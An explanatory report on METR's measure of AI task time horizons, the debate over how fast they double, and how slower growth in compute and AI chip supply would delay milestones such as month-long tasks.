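# Limits on AI compute growth and the seven-month doubling of AI capability

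## What the seven-month doubling measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR found that the time horizon of the best systems, on tasks mostly from software work, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The computing power behind AI also grew exponentially over those years.

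Forecasters extend the seven-month trend to estimate when AI will carry out projects that take people weeks or months. This assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, but growth in computing power may not. It depends on chips, data centers, electricity, investment and public consent, and a shortage of any of them could slow it. To judge what a slowdown would do, it helps to know what has been doubling and how well it can be measured.

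### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, starts from a set of 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, with the goal of making it thirty times faster.

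METR then timed people on the tasks. METR staff did the very short ones, and outside professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, did most of the rest. Together they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each.

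Next, each AI system attempts the same tasks, about eight times each. The language model works inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and code on a computer. A scoring script marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to that decline. In its simplest form the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

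where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h the odds are even, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β very close to 1, so the model's odds of success are roughly 59 minutes divided by the length of the task. The odds are about four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task, one to four (20%) on a four-hour task, and one to eight (11%) on an eight-hour task. The 80% horizons in the paper were generally about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, a large drop for anyone who needs reliable work.

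A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the system works. METR's running record of its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes, and found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

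### The original trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. The line runs from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Its slope corresponds to a doubling every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 per year. The 80% horizons are shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days.

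Even then, the seven-month doubling time may have been too slow for the latest models. Time horizons doubled about every three months among models released in 2024, but the paper reports that rate with much less confidence because it is based on only a handful of systems.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, the same as METR got from the old tasks with the newer models added. For models released since 2023, though, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. The AI systems were mostly the same in both calculations, so the difference came mainly from the tasks. The new task set lowered the time-horizon estimates for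 two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. The choice of tasks therefore changed the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it built harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

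| Models covered | Tasks | Published | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | March 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Enlarged set of 228; original set for the oldest models | January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Enlarged set of 228 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Enlarged set of 228 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
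| Recent pace, as of November 2026 | Largely software, with new, harder tasks | November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

Seven months is the historical doubling time from 2019 to 2025, and 3.6 months (110 days) is the recent one. The end points give a rough check on the recent figure, since going from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The table does not show growth speeding up further during 2026, because 110 days is longer than the 89 days that METR had already estimated for models since 2024. The choice of tasks matters enough that the difference between 110 and 89 days probably means little, but it is much harder to explain the gap between either figure and seven months that way.

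### Uncertain horizons, a steadier slope

Estimates of individual models' horizons are very imprecise, especially the long ones. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set and estimated the lengths of the others. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She still counted the result as evidence that her forecast from only weeks before, a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, had been too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

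The shape of the curve causes trouble too. A logistic curve leaves almost no room for failure on very easy tasks, yet AI systems do occasionally fail them. To accommodate those failures the fitted curve has to become flatter, and a flatter curve reaches further to the right. METR (2026) demonstrated the effect in a March note on its modelling choices, by refitting the Opus 4.6 data with every failure on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success. The edited model is strictly better than the real one. Its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours where the real one had 12, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, a defensible choice in case developers had trained on them, cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

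The human times are also imprecise. The same note estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. According to the note, correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

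None of this changes the doubling time much. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart move up by the same distance and the slope of the line is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published on 29 November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, including the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

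Errors in METR's estimated task lengths change the measured doubling time only if their proportional size varies with task length, and it is not certain that the estimates are free of such errors. If tasks METR rates at 27 hours really take 13.5, while its one-hour tasks really take an hour, there have been 3.75 doublings since March 2025 instead of 4.75, and the doubling time over that period is 5.3 months instead of 4.2. METR (2026), in a January essay on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors, concedes that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR has not released the data needed to test this.

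Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably makes the growth in ability in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because the leading models crossed that range in those years, from around 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. It cannot explain the growth since then, which took place where difficulty does rise with task length.

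The past doubling rate is fairly well established, but the chart is less useful for forecasting than its popularity suggests. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable growth curves fit the enlarged data set about equally well but diverge sharply after the last data point. METR has explained its choice of curve by saying that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no slowing that would justify a curve that levels off. That is a fair defence of the exponential as a description of past growth, but it doesn't show that the trend would continue if its causes changed.

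### Judgment and real work

The original set included only tasks that a script could score. Real work is often vaguer, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, scarce resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional point of messiness lowered success rates by roughly 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. No task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. But progress was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves.

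That reassurance comes from 2023 and 2024, before most of the speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. METR's own November update included other kinds of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. No one has a doubling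 time for tasks that depend on judgment, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made a sharper criticism the day after METR's update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI on their own staff's work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated frontier for 1 September, 26.7 hours, was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. These last two ratios imply that AI at OpenAI and Google reliably handles tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

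The larger ratios look overstated. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. METR's direct measurement is almost the same, 27 hours, but at 50% success. The 80% horizon is usually four to five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that still holds, the best public models have an 80% horizon of five to seven hours, about thirty times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is still a very large gap, and it is close to what Naam found in his like-for-like comparison.

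METR had already acknowledged much of this. The people it times start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so they are slower than someone who does. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's figures reflect how fast its own researchers work, that difference in familiarity alone could account for much of the gap. The January essay also says that developers can train on anything a script can grade, which makes it very hard to create graded tasks that don't overstate AI's ability at all. Horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, it says, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Nor does a horizon of some number of hours mean that people can hand over all work shorter than that. The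 essay does defend the long-run slope.

Naam also disputes the growth rate. He writes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Five months of data from one company is limited evidence, and OpenAI's own numbers are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. With β set to 1 in METR's formula, that rise in the odds means a horizon 2.8 times as long after seven months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. The calculation is rough, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, but it suggests that AI is improving on real work at roughly the measured pace, from a much lower starting point,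 while reliability lags.

The slope of the trend is what matters for the effect of compute. A constant gap between benchmark and workplace delays every milestone by the same number of doublings, whereas a longer doubling time causes a delay that grows with the number of doublings left. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from o1. Halving o1's horizon pushed the date back by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time pushed it back by 4.8 years.

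### Where compute comes in

Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured either in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers use training compute to produce one model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well and solves practice problems. They use experiment compute to test ideas such as a new design, a different mix of data or another training method, and most of these runs never lead to a product. They use inference compute to run finished models for customers or their own staff. All three can lengthen the time horizon. A bigger training run usually yields a more capable model, experiments lead to methods that make the next run more productive, and extra inference lets a model reason for longer or try a problem more than once.

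Training compute has grown at a rate comparable to that of the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues cite figures showing that the training compute of the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, doubling every 6 to 10 months. In METR's original tests, over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert's time would have cost, so developers could have spent much more on inference for each task and still paid less than they would have for a human expert.

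Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with extra work on algorithms partly offsetting the loss. They did not estimate the size of the slowdown, which greatly affects when AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen by about September 2027. At the historical pace of seven months, it would take until the middle of 2028, and at half the historical pace, until the end of 2029. If compute growth slows, the date will depend on how closely growth in the time horizon is tied to growth in compute.

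## How compute growth is linked to capability growth

The closest proposed link is strict proportion between the two growth rates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that if a developer's research compute (its training and experiment compute together) grows half as fast, the time horizon of its models will also grow half as fast. The argument needs only two equations and two historical trends, but its weak point is that the second equation leaves out the researchers.

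### The two equations

The first equation connects the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the training compute behind the model, and A is the accumulated gain from better algorithms. If A is 10, a developer can do with one operation what used to take ten. F can be any smooth function, but the equation assumes that making a training run ten times larger has the same effect on the time horizon as making the algorithms ten times better.

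The second equation describes how quickly developers improve their algorithms:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^b

E is experiment compute, k is a constant, and λ and b are positive numbers. More experiments speed up progress, but past progress slows it down because developers find the easy improvements first. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 for technology in general, using researchers where Whitfill and colleagues use experiment compute.

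Suppose experiment compute stopped growing. Developers would go on finding improvements, but A^b would keep rising against a fixed E^λ, and the growth rate of A would sink towards zero. For A to grow steadily, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^b, which requires

growth of A = (λ / b) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress moves towards this rate whatever its starting point. When A grows more slowly than this, E^λ grows faster than A^b, so progress speeds up. When A grows faster than this, the reverse happens.

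Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate (the logarithm of the yearly factor) is the growth of A plus the growth of C, and the time horizon grows γ times as fast as that. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, and the result is

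growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of research compute

The 1 stands for larger training runs and λ/b for better algorithms. A compute slowdown acts through both.

Strict proportion then requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant because time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would be impossible under these equations if γ had been changing. A constant γ makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ.

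They used OpenAI, the developer with the most available data, for the compute record. They reconstructed its spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, excluding the cost of serving users. They then converted dollars into FLOP, with some guesswork about the chips, their prices and how busy they were. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate.

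That match is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially keep a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one drives the other. The causal claim comes from the equations, so it is only as reliable as those equations.

Algorithmic progress also takes time to adjust when compute growth changes. If λ is 1, the gap between its actual rate and its long-run rate halves in roughly one doubling time of experiment compute. At the historical pace that is about seven months, and Whitfill and colleagues reasonably ignore this lag. They expect it to be only slightly longer after a slowdown, but it would be over two years if compute grew just 1.37-fold a year. After a sharp slowdown, algorithmic progress would therefore stay above its new long-run rate for a while, and the first delays would be smaller than the formula implies.

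### A test on two model families

Researchers can test the first equation on existing models. If the algorithms stay the same and only training compute varies, a plot of time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for any set of algorithms. Developers often release families of models in several sizes, trained by nearly the same method. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

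This gave 30 data points. After each combination of family and benchmark was allowed its own average, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, whereas a developer making the best use of its compute would train larger models on more. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same accuracy in predicting text. This raised the R² to 0.949, with γ at about 0.454.

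With γ at 0.454, ten times the training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Larger training runs alone cannot explain the historical trend. If training compute had grown fourfold a year with no change in algorithms, the time horizon would have doubled about every 13 months. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms must have improved about 3.5-fold a year to make up the difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

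Whitfill and colleagues call the test consistent with their theory but not decisive, which is fair. Both model families date from 2024, and neither includes the kind of reasoning model that has set the recent records. Developers train those models at length on problems with checkable answers. Scaling laws for that sort of training remain largely unpublished, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show how experiment compute affects the search for better ones. By Whitfill and colleagues' own numbers, better algorithms account for about half of the growth in effective compute, and this part of the argument has had no comparable test.

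### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast by applying the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth at OpenAI to the company's plans. *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*, published by Efrati and Muppidi in September 2025, had reported OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

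The slowdown in compute growth delays the projected date for AI to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The earlier date agrees with *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which projects that AI will complete work of that length at the end of 2029 if the long-run trend continues. The delay is only two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability, but about seven years for one-month tasks at 80%.

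Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require fall in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 21 when the horizon is 20 hours, a 40-hour horizon needs one more doubling and arrives 14 months late. A 160-hour horizon needs three and arrives 42 months late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so reaching a given length at 80% takes about 2.3 extra doublings. Those take 16 months on the historical trend, but four years at one doubling every 21 months. The delays of two, four and seven years imply that the time horizon doubles only about every 19 to 23 months in the slow period of the forecast.

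Compute and time horizon grew at about the same rate at OpenAI, so if research compute grew g-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The last column starts from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 and ends at one working month of 167 hours, at 50% success.

| Growth of research compute per year | Example | Doubling time of the time horizon | Date of a one-month horizon |
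|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | The historical pace continues | 7 months | Mid-2028 |
| 2.5-fold | Research compute grows as fast as sales of new AI computing power | 9 months | Late 2028 |
| 2-fold | Compute doubles every year | 12 months | Mid-2029 |
| 1.37-fold | Spending stays flat and chips give 37% more computing per dollar each year | 26 months | Second half of 2032 |

The 2.5-fold figure is the growth in computing power sold since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a few years if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* examines this possibility.

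Time horizons are now growing faster than in any row of the table. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Because chips have also improved, that buys about four times as much compute, including what is used to serve users. At the old ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, the time horizon should then double about every six months, but METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. Either the ratio has risen or something other than compute is contributing more than it did. If the higher ratio lasts, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time to 7.2 months, which is roughly the historical pace.

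OpenAI's plans have changed since the forecast too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, by early 2026 the company expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts with 2026, it leaves around $343 billion for 2028 to 2030, or growth of about 31% a year after spending doubles in 2027. With chips improving by 37% a year, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year and the time horizon would double every 14 months. That is still a marked slowdown, though milder than in the original forecast. A July presentation raised planned spending through 2030 to $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, from about $600 billion for compute in February, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the two categories may not match.

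### Shares, scale and sudden cuts

The formula treats research compute as one quantity, which works if training and experiments keep fixed shares. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These estimates cover only one period for each company, so they can't show whether the shares are stable, and OpenAI's probably shifted in 2025. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

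Whitfill and colleagues point out that the formula still works when the shares shift if the ratio of experiment compute to training compute equals λ/b, and they consider this plausible. But they put λ/b at 0.95, which implies a nearly even split, and OpenAI's spending was split about nine to one. The formula therefore works only if the shares stay constant. If training compute stayed flat in a year when total research compute rose by 80%, the two equations would give only a little over half the horizon growth implied by the total. Yet time horizons grew unusually fast in 2025. Either algorithms improved much faster than before, or the size of the final training run has become a poor measure of what goes into a model.

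The forecast also assumes that the power law continues past 2025. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that each increase in compute extends time horizons less than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline with compute, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the forecast delays grew. The delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven, because with diminishing returns more compute still has to be added when the slowdown begins. If returns are increasing, the delays in the main forecast are too long. The faster growth in time horizons since 2023 suggests increasing returns, but faster algorithmic progress would explain it equally well.

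It is also uncertain whether algorithms and compute simply multiply. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main text-prediction stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in very large training runs, a developer that stopped scaling up would also lose some of the benefit of new algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to exploit them. Capability would then depend more heavily on compute than it does in Whitfill and colleagues' analysis. But the pattern may also have arisen because developers expected to have more compute every year and so had little reason to search for methods that work well without it. A compute shortage would give them a reason to search for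 such methods.

The discussion so far concerns gradual slowdowns. The formula is a poor guide to a sudden loss of compute because it multiplies all of C by A, as if every past operation had benefited from today's algorithms. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, instead applies each improvement only to operations spent after its discovery. It compares a developer whose research compute stops growing with one whose research compute falls to a tenth and stays there. It estimates that the second developer takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. That developer makes discoveries more slowly because it can run fewer experiments. Its smaller training runs also need better algorithms to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. The slowdown is less than tenfold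 because a tenfold cut in compute slows the search for better algorithms by less than tenfold. It would reach tenfold only if further improvements were extremely hard to find.

### Researchers, human and artificial

The second equation has no term for research staff. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by assuming that compute for testing ideas limits developers, and that more researchers would add little. They also work out a version in which research effort is a weighted product of experiment compute and staff. In this version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows along with compute growth, which is likely when the same investors pay for both, the cut is again 50%.

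The 45% figure mistakenly gives staff a weight of 0.67. It cites Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but in that article 0.67 is the weight on compute, based on a guess that compute takes 59 to 75% of research spending. With the weights corrected, and using that article's estimate that OpenAI's compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 47%. The mistake therefore understates the importance of compute. Even if staff had two-thirds of the weight and tripled every year, the cut would still be about 36%.

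Fixed weights are a strong assumption, because they allow researchers to make up for missing compute to the same degree however scarce compute becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to try to measure how far one can replace the other. Researchers and compute are good substitutes in the first model, but researchers can hardly replace compute at all in the second, which accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading AI models do.

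Tom Davidson, who disputes that compute is the bottleneck, works through a case between those answers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his example, compute and researchers are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 (1 corresponds to the fixed weights above, and 0 to no substitution). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute limited it. At an elasticity of 0, they would add nothing.

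AI researchers differ from human ones in that they run on chips, and better algorithms make them cheaper to run. Putting them into the weighted version in place of people has two effects. A compute slowdown now shrinks the growth of the workforce as well, so hiring no longer cushions the blow. But each improvement in algorithms also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to both compute and A, and w is the weight on research labor, the steady rate becomes

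growth of A = r / (1 − w × r) × growth of compute, where r = λ/b

With r at 0.95 and w at one third, algorithms improve 1.39 times as fast as compute grows, up from 0.95 times. Time horizons grow about 23% faster for the same growth in compute, but halving compute growth still halves horizon growth, so automating research is not enough to break the proportionality. It breaks when w × r reaches 1, because algorithms can then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Here w × r is 0.32. Ho and Whitfill reach the same conclusion by a different method. Most of their central estimates of r are above 1, but all of them fall below the threshold once they account for the compute that experiments need.

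That conclusion depends on experiments needing as much compute as before. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed per experiment, the same chips can run more experiments, and the multiplier becomes r / (1 − r). This is 19 when r is 0.95, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. Ho and Whitfill's ranges for r extend to both sides of 1, so the formula gives anything from a modest boost to an explosion. The outcome depends largely on whether small experiments can replace tests at the scale of the largest models, which need more compute with each generation. Whitfill and Wu's two results differ on this same point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more detailed model of AI-run research, doesn't resolve the question because it deliberately leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute.

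Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, try to measure directly how much AI progress speeds up AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that would be a gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equations includes this use of compute.

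## How fast the supply of AI chips is growing

In the long run, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the total from what they earn.

### Counting chips from revenue

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its quarterly revenue from data center computing products. Epoch AI uses what Nvidia's executives tell investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price. Google's chips, called TPUs, take more guesswork because Google buys them for its own use through the design company Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly $13 billion of that came from custom processors, and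 Google probably paid about $12 billion of the $13 billion. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get the price. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Amazon, Epoch AI starts with two large data centers that have about 1.3 million Amazon chips, which it takes to be around half the total.

Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, and Google's older TPU v5e as a fifth.

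Epoch AI's estimates are rough, but they can be checked against one disclosure from Nvidia. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors in which types of chip customers bought can matter more than errors in how many. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Google's purchases in January 2026, its estimate of TPU compute rose by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%. Being off by the same percentage every year would not change the estimated growth rate, but misdating a switch to a faster chip would.

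### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The time horizon has historically doubled at the same pace. In October Epoch AI reported that supply had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

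Both figures describe the compute sold per quarter, since Epoch AI also fitted the January trend to quarterly sales. The gap between them comes mostly from 2023, when ChatGPT's success and the new H100 sharply increased demand for chips. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, Nvidia and Google together account for about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year, which is the January figure. Chip sales have been growing at the slower rate since 2024, so the October estimate doesn't indicate that supply suddenly slowed in 2026. Time horizons have grown faster over that same period.

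Training and serving models depend on the whole stock of working chips, which doesn't grow at the same rate as sales. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million during the year. The table extends those figures in two ways, ignoring chips that wear out.

| End of year | Stock if yearly additions grow 2.5-fold | Stock if yearly additions stay at the 2025 level |
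|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 53 million (2.7-fold growth) | 33 million (1.7-fold) |
| 2027 | 137 million (2.6-fold) | 47 million (1.4-fold) |
| 2028 | 345 million (2.5-fold) | 60 million (1.3-fold) |

The stock of chips responds late to changes in sales. After a slowdown, it keeps growing faster than sales for a year or two. Even if sales stopped growing, developers would gain compute every year, though by a shrinking percentage. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. About 16 million of the 20 million chips sold were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or only 12 million if it takes two.

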